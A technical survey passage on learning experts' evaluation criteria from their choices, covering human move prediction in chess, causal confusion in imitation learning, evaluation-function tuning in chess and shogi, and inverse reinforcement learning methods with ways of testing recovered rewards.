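### Predicting human moves

The longest line of work on predicting human choices is the Maia family. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained nine networks, each on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating range. Each network with listed results matched between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves at the rating level it predicted best. Versions of Stockfish matched 33% to 41%, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. Each Maia network did best on players close to the level it had learned from. The networks also predicted serious mistakes better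 than Leela did, which an evaluation function built for strong play is not designed to do.

Monroe and colleagues compared the later models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, leaving out each game's opening moves and moves made in time trouble.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020), using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024), one network that takes the rating as an input | 52.0% |
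| Allie (2025), which reads the game as a sequence of moves | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

No model could predict moves with 100% accuracy, because equally strong players choose different moves in the same position. Four of de Groot's five grandmasters chose the same move, so even a perfect model that had to name one move would match only four of them. It is hard to say how far 57.1% is from the highest possible accuracy.

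High accuracy at predicting human moves shows that a model has found regularities in players' choices, including the errors typical of a given level. It is weaker evidence about players' criteria for evaluating positions, because some of the accuracy doesn't come from judging the position. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small search to Maia to account for the consequences of moves, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. When they gave it the previous six moves by each side, accuracy rose by about 3 points. Maia-3 is also more accurate when given the previous seven positions.

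Except under a few rules, such as the one on repetition, earlier moves don't affect how good a chess position is, but they do carry information about the player. Monroe and colleagues suggest that people form plans and reveal weaknesses as a game goes on. A model that uses this information will match more of the player's moves without evaluating the position any better.

### Relying on a by-product of the decision

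Information about past actions can also mislead a network trained to copy an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the one with the dashboard in its image drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on. In the recordings the light and the braking always went together, but on the road the light doesn't come on until the network brakes.

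A clone can base its choice on something that accompanies the expert's decision but isn't a reason for it, an error called *causal confusion*. For example, when a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the brake light comes on because the driver has already decided to brake. A network that relies on the light can reproduce the decision without learning anything about pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. The clones then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or never reached it, even though they had more information. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted held-out expert moves better than the ordinary clone but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a network that could see the car's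 recent path had lower prediction error than one that couldn't, but covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the candidates act and comparing their rewards. Both need something beyond the original record. Later work has looked for other sources of help:

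- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with clones that repeat the previous action. It needs no further interaction with the environment, but it relies on knowing in advance which cue is misleading.
- *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people were looking, so that the clone gives weight to the same parts of the image.
- *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and this works until someone moves the bowl.

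*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a "standing hazard". According to the paper, each instance has so far needed either its own fix or the general but resource-intensive remedy of consulting the expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

Chess has no obvious counterpart to the brake light that a driving model can wrongly learn to use as a cue for braking, because the board shows nearly everything that matters. The move history given to Maia-3 could in principle cause the same kind of error. The risk is smaller while Maia only predicts moves in games between people, because those histories resemble its training data. It would grow if Maia played whole games, because its predictions would then depend on its own earlier moves as if they reflected a human plan.

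### Information that the record leaves out

A clone may also lack information that the expert used. Suppose a driver stops at a junction only when they hear an ambulance, which happens 10% of the time. If the recordings have no sound, the best prediction from the video is a 10% chance of stopping. A clone that follows this prediction will stop as often as the driver does but at random, so when an ambulance does come, it will drive on 90% of the time.

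The missing sound would also mislead anyone trying to infer values from the choices. The driver has two firm preferences, one for each situation, but an observer who assumes softmax choice would infer a single moderate preference for driving on, with occasional departures from it. Under that assumption, frequencies of 90% and 10% mean that driving on is better than stopping by log 9, or about 2.2 temperature units. More recordings without sound would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

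Missing information does not always hurt a clone's performance. If the driver sometimes takes the left lane out of habit and the lane doesn't affect the journey, a clone can choose lanes at random and do just as well. Missing information causes trouble when the hidden factor affects both the expert's choice and how well that choice turns out. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for whether cloning can match the expert's performance given what the learner observes. The test uses a diagram of which variables influence which others. Drawing the diagram requires knowing that the hidden factor exists, which the record alone may not reveal.

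In chess, tournament standings affect players' choices, but a model whose only input is the board will treat that effect as random variation.

### Clones that outplay the people they learned from

A network trained to copy weak chess players can play better than any of them, which suggests that cloning reproduces more than surface habits. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to continue written records of Lichess games, one on players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The networks received only these records, without the board or the rules. Those trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

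They did so only at a low *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how the network turns its probabilities into moves. At a temperature of 1, the network picks each move as often as its probabilities indicate. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. (This temperature applies to the network's output and is separate from the one that describes the expert's own variability.)

Zhang and colleagues prove that a network sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of the players it learned from, if all of them face the same positions equally often. Such a network is an average of the players, so its expected reward is the average of theirs. Sampling at a low temperature instead amounts to taking a majority vote among the players.

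Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of ten worse moves 6% of the time. A clone trained on their moves and sampled at a temperature of 1 is also right 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it is right every time. But if the players all make the same mistake 60% of the time, such as taking a pawn offered as a trap, the low-temperature clone will make that mistake every time. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, so it removes their errors only when those errors differ from player to player.

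The experiment's details are consistent with this account. When the researchers lowered the temperature of the network trained on players rated up to 1000, it chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, with large gains concentrated in a few positions where an individual might blunder. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Those players' moves varied less, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one.

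This is evidence that players' choices reflect more than habit. If players share a rough sense of which moves are better and err independently around it, their most common move will be the one this sense favours, and a clone can choose it more consistently than any of them. Similarly, psychologists have found that simple formulas fitted to experts' judgements sometimes outperform the experts. But choosing the most common move depends only on which move comes first, so the clone can win more games this way without ranking the other moves correctly or estimating how much they differ. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the clone removes errors, and they say they have no evidence that it finds solutions beyond a human expert.

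In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of independent errors more directly by training a language model on simulated experts' writing about fictional people and places. Each of the 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts and made its own errors about the rest. At a low temperature, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

Real people often share misconceptions, but Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In the first, people write more about what they know well, so better-informed answers are more frequent. This might happen in chess because players steer towards openings they have studied. In the second, the model combines facts that no single expert knew all of. Both depend on differences between experts, so neither works when cloning a single person.

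A clone may also represent more than its choices show. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to play as a weak player but finds the best move when set to play as a strong one. At settings below 1200, it chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of the position into move probabilities, making a separate version for each chess concept, such as a threat to a particular piece. With the new layers, Maia-2 chose the best move in 82.8% of positions that had not been used to train them, so most of the information needed for the better move was already present at the weak setting. Separate probes of the network's internal states supported this conclusion.

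Maia-2 learned from strong players too, so the better moves need not have come from weak players' games. Jiao and colleagues also found that each new layer lost much of its advantage on positions involving other concepts. Maia-2 can make an 1100-rated player's mistake while internally representing the threat that the player may have missed, so a clone that matches a novice's moves is not a reliable guide to the novice's criteria.

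## Fitting an evaluation function so that search picks the expert's moves

A cloned network gives move probabilities for a position but does not show the criteria behind them. An older method fits an evaluation function, a weighted sum of hand-written features, by adjusting the weights until a search that scores positions with it chooses the expert's moves. Anyone can read the resulting weights, such as the value of a bishop in pawns, so this looks like the most direct way to find the criteria the expert uses.

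### The objective and one small step

Suppose an expert played move d in position p, and m is any other legal move. The program searches ahead after each move and arrives at a score s for it. The expert's move should score highest. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, turn this into the task of minimising

J = Σ T(s(p, d) − s(p, m)), where T(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(ax)),

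and the sum runs over every alternative in every recorded position. T is near 0 when the expert's move is well ahead of the alternative and near 1 when it is well behind, so J is roughly the number of alternatives that outscore the expert's moves. The constant a sets how sharply T falls between the two.

The program scores the position at the end of the best line of play that the search has found, rather than the position straight after the move, because a capture may win a pawn that the opponent wins back a move later.

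Take an evaluation with two features, extra pawns and pawns sheltering the king, whose weights are 100 and 30. The expert has three legal moves:

- The expert's choice is a quiet move that ends with no extra pawn and two sheltering pawns, and it scores 60.
- Grabbing a pawn ends with one extra pawn and no shelter, and it scores 100.
- A third move ends with no extra pawn and one sheltering pawn, and it scores 30.

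The program would grab the pawn. With a = 0.0273, the value Hoki and Kaneko used, the pawn grab adds 0.75 to J and the third move adds 0.31, for a total of about 1.05.

The derivative of J with respect to a weight is the sum, over all the alternatives, of −aT(1 − T) times the amount of that feature the expert's move has over the alternative. This is +0.005 for the pawn weight and −0.016 for the shelter weight, so lowering the pawn weight and raising the shelter weight reduces J. Changing each by one unit gives a pawn weight of 99 and a shelter weight of 31, and lowers J to 1.03. After 14 such steps the weights are 86 and 44, and the expert's move scores higher than the pawn grab for the first time, by 88 to 86.

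From this choice, the program can learn only that two sheltering pawns are worth more than one extra pawn. Weights of 50 and 80 would also fit, as would 172 and 88. A feature that has the same value after every legal move does not affect the comparison.

### From checkers to Deep Blue

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* traces the approach to the second version of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from 1967. Samuel counted how often each feature rated a rejected move above the expert's and used these counts to set the weights. Thomas Nitsche brought the idea to chess in 1982.

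The team behind Deep Thought, the chess program that later became Deep Blue, used search and grandmasters' moves to tune its evaluation function. Andreas Nowatzyk wrote the tuning program in the spring of 1988. It used least squares, which finds the weights whose scores come closest to a set of correct scores, but nobody had correct scores for chess positions. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program* explains that fitting the evaluation to its own scores would only have returned the same weights, so the team used the scores Deep Thought reached after searching ahead. According to Hoki and Kaneko, the team also shifted the score of the grandmaster's move wherever another move scored higher.

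Their examples were the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland report in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* (2005) that the team found maximising agreement with grandmasters was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly. Anantharaman, another member of the team, later developed algorithms to maximise agreement directly. The developers of the checkers program Chinook tried Deep Thought's approach in 1990 but gave up because it produced no weights as good as their hand-tuned ones.

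Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, gave comparison training its name. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), he argued that experts in many fields do not think in numerical scores, and that scoring every bad option would take them far too long. Recording which option they choose is much easier. His network received two backgammon positions and learned to output 1 if the expert preferred the first and 0 otherwise. An ordinary network trained this way might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tesauro ruled this out by building the network from two matching halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number. Each half is therefore an evaluation function, learned without any scores from experts.

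The expert was Tesauro himself, who recorded 400 games in which he played both sides. In the largest and hardest class of positions, the network matched his choice in 65% of the positions held back from training. An earlier network, which he had trained to score moves one at a time, matched 58%, even though it had 8,000 weights and the new one had about 300. Adding hidden units, which let a network combine features in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, brought no improvement. A weighted sum could therefore reproduce about two-thirds of his choices in these positions. The program built from such networks won 42% of its games against him.

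In 2001 Tesauro applied comparison training to chess. Gomboc and colleagues say that he used expert positions to show that the 1996 version of Deep Blue underweighted king safety. Its developers raised the king safety weights for the 1997 rematch against Garry Kasparov, and later analysis showed the change was important. But Tesauro's method adjusted fewer than 200 weights, and Hoki and Kaneko point out that he never said whether the method had set any of Deep Blue's weights automatically.

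### Forty million weights in shogi

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Material matters less than in chess, so a program depends more on evaluating where the pieces are placed. Hoki and Kaneko's method, Minimax Tree Optimization, set the weights for the shogi program Bonanza.

Bonanza's evaluation has 13 piece values and a very large number of patterns. A pattern may be a king and one other piece on particular squares, both kings and one other piece, or a king and two other pieces. The last kind accounts for 44 million of the roughly 47 million weights, though no more than about 2,800 features occur in any one position. The method repeats a loop:

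1. The program searches after every legal move in every recorded position, and notes the last position of each best line. The search is very shallow, one move deep plus any captures that follow.
2. It calculates, for each weight, whether an increase would raise or lower J.
3. It changes each weight by one unit in the direction that lowers J.

New weights can change the best lines, but searching is slow, so the program runs the second and third steps 32 times before searching again.

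The steps are equal because J responds to common features more than ten million times as strongly as to rare ones. Steps proportional to the response would hardly move the weights of rare features. Hoki and Kaneko also fixed the sum of the 13 piece values at 6,500 and added a penalty on the size of all other weights. Without the penalty, the program kept improving on its training games but began to do worse on new ones after about 50 rounds. With the penalty, 96.3% of the weights ended at exactly zero, leaving around 1.7 million in use.

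The training data contained 4.5 million expert moves from 47,566 games, most of them between professionals. Each move had an average of about 82 alternatives, giving 368 million comparisons. After 200 rounds of training, which took about a week, the program's first choice matched the expert's in 37% of positions from 1,000 unseen games. Random choices would match the expert's in just over 1% of positions.

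The program also became much stronger. Hoki and Kaneko first tested a smaller evaluation, with piece values and the patterns of a king and one other piece. It won 11.2% of games against a largely hand-tuned program that searched the same number of positions before they fitted the patterns, and 59.4% afterwards. With comparison training on the same features, it never won more than 19.5%. Bonanza won the 2013 World Computer Shogi Championship with the full set of weights. By then, no program with a conventional handcrafted evaluation had finished in the top five for five years.

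Adding the 44 million weights for a king and two other pieces gave a further gain, which held up when the program searched more deeply than in training. The program with these weights won 77% of its games against the program without them when both searched to depth 2, and 84% when both searched to depth 8. The weights seem to describe something about positions that remains useful in deeper searches. If they had only made up for what a shallow search overlooks, their advantage should have shrunk as the search deepened. Even so, a professional does not consult 1.7 million separate weights.

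### How far the moves determine the weights

When Hoki and Kaneko applied comparison training to the 13 piece values, all kept growing after about 100 rounds while their ratios stayed the same. The example with two features shows why. Once its weights reach 86 and 44, doubling both doubles every lead, which lowers J from 0.72 to 0.56 without changing any choice. As long as most comparisons already come out right, larger weights improve this kind of objective. Any attempt to infer values from choices has this ambiguity of scale. Fixing the sum of the piece values stops the growth, but the researchers chose the total of 6,500, so it is not evidence about shogi players.

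The weights can also change with little effect on the moves. In the full evaluation function, agreement with unseen expert moves settled after about 100 rounds, but the weights for patterns such as two gold generals (mid-ranking pieces) near the king were still changing when the run ended. Stopping at round 100 or round 200 would give equally good predictors of professional moves but different accounts of the experts' criteria.

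Even among the piece values, experts' moves determine some much more precisely than others. Hoki and Kaneko varied two values at a time while keeping the other eleven fixed. Changing a pawn's value by 500 altered the objective by about 0.04, whereas the same change for a promoted lance altered it by only 0.0004. Professionals' moves therefore contain little evidence of how they value a promoted lance, even if they have a firm opinion about it.

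The objective had two separate minima for the gold general and the bishop, and also for the pawn and the promoted lance, so the method could settle on either of two pairs of values in each case, depending on where it started. The objective also had sharp creases where two pieces became equal in value, because trading one for the other switches from a loss to a gain at that point. The choice of move often depends less on a piece's exact value than on which trades that value makes favorable.

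To see how much this matters when all 13 values can vary, the researchers started the method from 444 random sets. It ended at many different minima, but these were fairly similar. On a scale where sets with identical proportions score 1, every result scored at least 0.925 against the best one, while the random starting sets were much more scattered. Sets that fitted the experts' moves better also tended to play better. The correlation between the objective, which is lower for a better fit, and playing strength was −0.60. The experts' moves therefore narrow down the rough proportions of the piece values but don't determine them exactly.

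The fitted values also depend on how deeply the program searches during training. A program using the best piece values from depth-1 searches won only 43.6% of games against one using the best values from depth-2 searches. People search differently from both, so even a perfect fit would give the weights that best reproduce a person's moves when combined with the program's search, and these may differ from the person's own. Separating a person's evaluation from their search requires a model of how people look ahead.

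The program plays somewhat better when it learns from stronger players. Hoki and Kaneko fitted the largest set of weights to amateur games and played the resulting versions against the one fitted to expert games. The version fitted to games by some of the weakest amateurs won 33% of its games, and the version fitted to games by some of the strongest won 42%. The test may understate how much the players' level matters, because each amateur version started from weights already fitted to the expert games.

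### Learning from preferences and from results

Backgammon offers an early comparison between learning from an expert's choices and learning from results. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes two of his programs. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games. It played at a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon title at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. After each move it adjusted its previous estimate of the result towards its new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result.

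TD-Gammon started from random weights and a plain description of the board, and it needed 200,000 games to play about as well as Neurogammon, which also had features that Tesauro had designed by hand. Once he gave TD-Gammon the same features, it far surpassed Neurogammon. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of training label, because TD-Gammon also had far more games to learn from.

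TD-Gammon's success is no evidence that it recovered the experts' evaluation. Tesauro saw its independence from the experts as an advantage, because backgammon experts had changed their minds about many beliefs they once held almost unanimously. A program that perfectly copied an earlier generation of experts would have copied those errors too. Robertie thought that in a few cases TD-Gammon had found better strategies than top players normally used.

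The two kinds of training also differ in what their scores mean. TD-Gammon estimates the result, so Tesauro could use its estimates in a formula for deciding when to offer to double the stakes, which depends on the chance of winning. Scores learned from comparisons between moves are a weaker basis for that decision. For most of a backgammon game, every full way of playing a 6 and a 4 moves the player's checkers ten spaces in total. A program can therefore learn little from choices between these moves about how much a lead in the race is worth, which a player needs to know when considering a double.

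Expert choices and successive predictions can complement each other. An expert's choice ranks positions reachable from the same point, while successive predictions connect a position to those that follow it. Gomboc and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in which a program that used both learned more effectively than programs that used only one. The program that used both consulted the expert only while its own predictions were still poor.

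A program can also learn the weights of hand-written features from game results. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (1998) started a chess program with sensible piece values and every other weight at zero. The program adjusted its weights while playing on the internet, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 over 308 games in three days.

### Fitting experts' written assessments

Some chess experts write down what they think of a position. *Chess Informant*, a series of annotated game collections, uses seven symbols that range from a decisive advantage for White to one for Black. Gomboc and colleagues collected 649,698 positions with these symbols and compared the symbols with the scores of Crafty, an open-source chess program. They used Kendall's tau because the symbols have an order but don't show whether the step from "slightly better" to "the upper hand" is as large as the next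 one.

Crafty agreed with the annotators much more when it searched deeper. Tau rose from 0.21 at depth 1 to 0.64 at depth 10, and the share of pairs in the same order, leaving out ties, rose from 63% to 88%. An annotator's symbol evidently reflects what follows from a position as well as how it looks, so a program that tries to match the symbols with little search has to approximate the effects of calculation through its weights.

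The researchers then adjusted 11 of Crafty's weights to maximise tau. When they started every weight at 50, far from its usual value, the program scored 2% against ordinary Crafty. After 300 rounds of adjustment, it scored 51%, and its weights for the bishop and knight were close to the usual three pawns. The assessments therefore contained enough information to turn a poor evaluation into a sound one.

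A second run, which started from Crafty's own weights, went wrong. The weight on king safety rose to almost four times its usual value, and a related weight changed so that the program counted its own king's safety heavily and the opponent's hardly at all. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that tau rose from 0.42 to 0.51 during this run. Meanwhile, the program's score against ordinary Crafty fell as low as 34%.

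The strange weights came from an unbalanced sample. Some symbols were far more common than others, and annotators were much more likely to judge a position in a player's favour just after that player had moved. When the researchers used equal numbers of positions for each symbol and each side to move, the strange weights disappeared and the program again scored about 50%. Someone who looked only at the rising agreement might have concluded that grandmasters care about little except their own king.

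Another weight changed for a better reason. Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, had penalized positions with many blocked pawns because people handle them better than his program did. Late in the run on the balanced sample, this penalty began to shrink. Blocked positions aren't bad in themselves, and the annotators were judging positions for strong human players rather than for Crafty against people, so they had no reason to share the penalty.

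### Copying another engine's scores

A learner that can copy an engine's scores may not acquire the engine's criteria. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* describes a program evolved to mimic the scores of Falcon, an engine whose evaluation has more than 100 parameters. The evolved program had fewer than 40, yet its scores on 5,000 new positions differed from Falcon's by an average of only 30 centipawns. It must have reached similar totals by dividing the credit differently among fewer features.

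The evolved program then beat Falcon by 544.5 points to 455.5 over 1,000 games. One likely reason is that its simpler evaluation runs faster and leaves more time for search. Another is that Falcon's scores came from searching two moves ahead, while the learner had to match them without searching. The learner's weights therefore included some of the results of Falcon's search, which improved its play but made its evaluation less like Falcon's own.

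Strong engines now learn mostly from game results and other engines' scores. In chess, fitting hand-written features to game results became popular after Peter Österlund described in 2014 how he tuned his engine, Texel. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* quotes his account of estimating about 400 weights from 64,000 games. His formula converts scores into expected results using a constant, which he set once to suit his existing evaluation and then kept fixed, so the scale was again a convention.

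Neural networks have since replaced most hand-written features. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a type of small, fast network first developed for shogi. Chess and shogi engines train such networks mainly on scores from engine searches, often combined with the results of games between engines. Leela Chess Zero relies on self-play instead.

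## Inverse reinforcement learning and how its recovered rewards are tested

Bonanza learned weights for features of a position and used them to score the position directly. Inverse reinforcement learning instead learns weights that define a reward, and computes the values of positions from that reward by planning. Many rewards fit the same choices, so researchers need ways to check whether the recovered reward resembles the expert's.

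### One round of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known method is *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and extended in 2010 to environments where chance affects the results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features and an expert who follows softmax choice. It runs as a loop:

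1. Guess a weight for each feature.
2. Find the softmax policy for that reward, working backwards from the end.
3. Calculate how much of each feature this policy collects on average, and how much the expert collected in the record.
4. Change each weight by a step size times (expert's total − policy's total), and return to step 2.

Suppose a driver crosses the grid below from the start to the goal, moving only up or right. Each of the six possible routes is four moves long. The two features are the numbers of road squares and mud squares the driver enters.

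| Plain | Plain | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Mud | Road |
| Start | Plain | Road |

Of the ten recorded trips, seven follow the bottom edge and then the road, two cross the mud and join the road at its upper square, and one goes around by the top left corner. The driver therefore averages 1.6 road squares and 0.2 mud squares per trip.

With both weights at zero, a temperature of 1 and no discounting, the goal has a value of 0, and so does every square with only one way forward. The mud square has two ways forward, so its value is log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69. From the plain square below it, the driver can go right to the road (value 0) or up to the mud (value 0.69). The plain square's value is therefore log(e⁰ + e⁰·⁶⁹) = 1.10, and the policy goes up with probability 2/3. There is no reward anywhere, so the entropy bonus alone gives squares with more onward routes higher values.

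Under this policy all six routes are equally likely. Four of them cross the mud, so the policy averages 0.67 mud squares. It also averages 0.67 road squares. With a step size of 1, the road weight becomes 1.6 − 0.67 = 0.93 and the mud weight becomes 0.2 − 0.67 = −0.47.

Solving again with these weights raises the probability of the route along the whole road from 17% to 54%. The policy now averages 1.35 road squares and 0.37 mud squares, much closer to the driver's totals. Repeating the loop brings the weights to about 1.13 for road and −1.13 for mud. The policy's totals then match the driver's exactly, and it takes the whole road 72% of the time, compared with seven trips out of ten in the record.

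Gleave and Toyer explain why it is reasonable to stop once the totals match. If the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, any policy with the same totals earns the same true reward, whatever the weights are. Many policies may match the totals, so the method picks the most random one, on the principle of making no assumptions beyond what the data require. They also show that the same loop finds the weights under which the record is most probable. Under this second interpretation, a neural network can replace the weighted sum, but the argument about matching totals then no longer applies.

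The guarantee covers performance and does not establish that the weights describe the driver's preferences. A driver who turns right out of habit would leave much the same record as one who prefers the road, and a method whose only features are road and mud would attribute the habit to a preference for road. If the road were moved to the left, the fitted reward would predict that the driver turns left, even though a habitual driver would still turn right.

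The 2010 extension matters when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a shortcut yields a reward of 5 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe route always yields 3. Applied here, the 2008 formula weights each whole trip by the probability of its outcome times exp(total reward), which gives the shortcut 79% of the trips, nearly all of them lucky. The 2010 version averages over the shortcut's possible outcomes before comparing the routes, 2.5 against 3, and gives the shortcut 38%. Fitting the 2008 formula to a real record could therefore lead a researcher to mistake an expert's luck for a preference.

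*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the procedures published in 2008 and 2010 miscalculate the policy's feature totals in some environments. The algorithm updates the reward weights by comparing those totals with the expert's, so any error in the totals passes into the weights.

### What other methods change

Margin-based methods, such as Ng and Russell's rule of picking the reward with the largest margin, came before maximum entropy methods and need no theory of how the expert makes mistakes. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the margin criterion generally biases the learned reward, which was a reason for turning to maximum entropy.

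The loop must also solve a planning problem at every round, and solving it exactly requires knowing the dynamics. This is easy on nine squares but very hard for a walking robot. Engineers have nevertheless applied inverse reinforcement learning at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter reward for Google Maps routes, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. They know of no larger published application.

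*Adversarial* methods alternate between training two networks instead of solving the whole problem each time. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the current policy's. The policy then trains for a while, earning a reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The best-known example, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), produces a policy but no usable reward, because once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can't tell them apart and outputs 0.5 everywhere.

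*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, a method that changes the discriminator so that a reward remains after training. The discriminator's output is exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f is a learned function and π is the current policy. When the policy matches the expert, the output is still 0.5, but f must now equal log π(a | s), which is again the copying reward.

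They therefore split f into two parts, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The part g depends only on the position and is meant to be the reward, while h absorbs the shaping. g recovers the true reward up to a constant, and h recovers the values of positions, if all three of these assumptions hold: the true reward depends only on the position, each action has one certain result, and all positions are linked in the sense described earlier. This is a rare case in which a method trained on choices can return an evaluation of positions.

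Inverse Q-learning learns action values directly, then subtracts the discounted value of the next position to get the reward. Moulin, Neu and Viano show in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) that the objective of IQ-Learn, a leading method of this kind, is closely related to a two-player game. One player chooses action values Q that make the expert's recorded choices look as much better than the policy's as possible, and the other adjusts the policy to close the gap.

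In Moulin and colleagues' version, the policy's performance comes within ε of the expert's after on the order of 1/ε² examples, provided that every policy's action values are weighted sums of known features. Unlike Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning, this one does not require the expert's policy to be among the candidates. But it does not extend to the action values, because if the policy matches the expert perfectly, the gap is zero for every Q and the contest gives no basis for preferring one set of action values over another.

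*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) starts from a cloned policy and inverts the softmax formula to find a reward for which that policy is already optimal. This reward is the copying reward multiplied by the temperature and shifted by a constant. If the clone is accurate, it is also the true reward plus shaping. A robot can practise with this reward and improve in situations the demonstrations did not cover. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses the same construction to fine-tune large robot-control models.

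### Earning the expert's return

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a new policy on it in the original environment and measuring that policy's *return*, the total true reward it earns over an episode. A high return shows that the learned reward leads to good behaviour in that environment.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that testing a policy trained on a learned reward reveals little about whether the reward is correct. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns to rank A first, C second and B last. The policy will go to A and pass the test. If A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the option the user likes least. A correct reward can also fail the test, because training may not produce a good policy from it.

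Fu and colleagues' benchmarks show that a method can do well on this test without recovering any reward. On a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, the expert scored 1537.9 and a random policy scored −108.1. GAIL, which does not recover a reward, scored 1358.7, ahead of AIRL's 1238.6. On a simulated swimmer, GAIL scored within one point of the expert's 141.1.

The Google Maps result has the same limitation. It is good evidence that the recommendations got better on the roads people already use, but a different reward that ranked routes on those roads in the same order would have produced the same improvement.

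### Comparing the learned reward with a known one

When researchers build the expert themselves, they know its true reward and can compare the learned reward with it directly. The simplest comparison is the correlation between the two across many steps. A high correlation means that the learned reward rises and falls with the true one on the sampled steps, but the learned reward may still be badly wrong on rare steps that matter.

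Two rewards can produce identical behaviour despite a low correlation. In the earlier example with positions X, Y and Z, the endings reward and the bonus reward do so with a correlation of only 0.17 across the six choices. This is possible because shaping can change the correlation, although differences of scale don't. According to Gleave and colleagues, correlating the total rewards of whole episodes has the same weakness.

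Their own measure, the EPIC distance, removes shaping before making the comparison. It replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ avg R(s′, ·, ·) − avg R(s, ·, ·) − γ avg R(·, ·, ·),

where each dot stands for an average over possible actions or positions. If shaping adds a charge for leaving s, the charge appears both in R(s, a, s′) and in the average reward for leaving s, so the subtraction cancels it. The second term cancels a bonus for arriving at s′ in the same way, and the last removes any constant. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two processed rewards. It runs from 0 for rewards that are equivalent on the steps compared to 1 for exact opposites.

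In the example, suppose the bonus reward adds 3 for any arrival at Z and subtracts 3 for any departure from it. Its EPIC distance from the endings reward is then zero. If it instead adds 3 for one particular move at X, regardless of where that move leads, the two rewards no longer differ only by shaping, and the distance can be greater than zero. A nonzero distance is correct here because the second version leads the agent to the wrong place when the routes are swapped.

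A small EPIC distance is a much stronger result than a matching return. Gleave and colleagues prove that the reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one is at most 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how well the sampled steps cover those that the best policies for the two rewards would take. The bound holds even for untested dynamics, but it can be very loose. On a grid of 100 squares with five actions, K can be as high as 50,000 when every conceivable step is sampled equally. With a discount of 0.95, the factor multiplying ‖R‖D is then 16 million, so the bound is useful only when D is tiny.

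A large distance is less conclusive, because in some environments no error lowers the return. For example, if the next position is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return.

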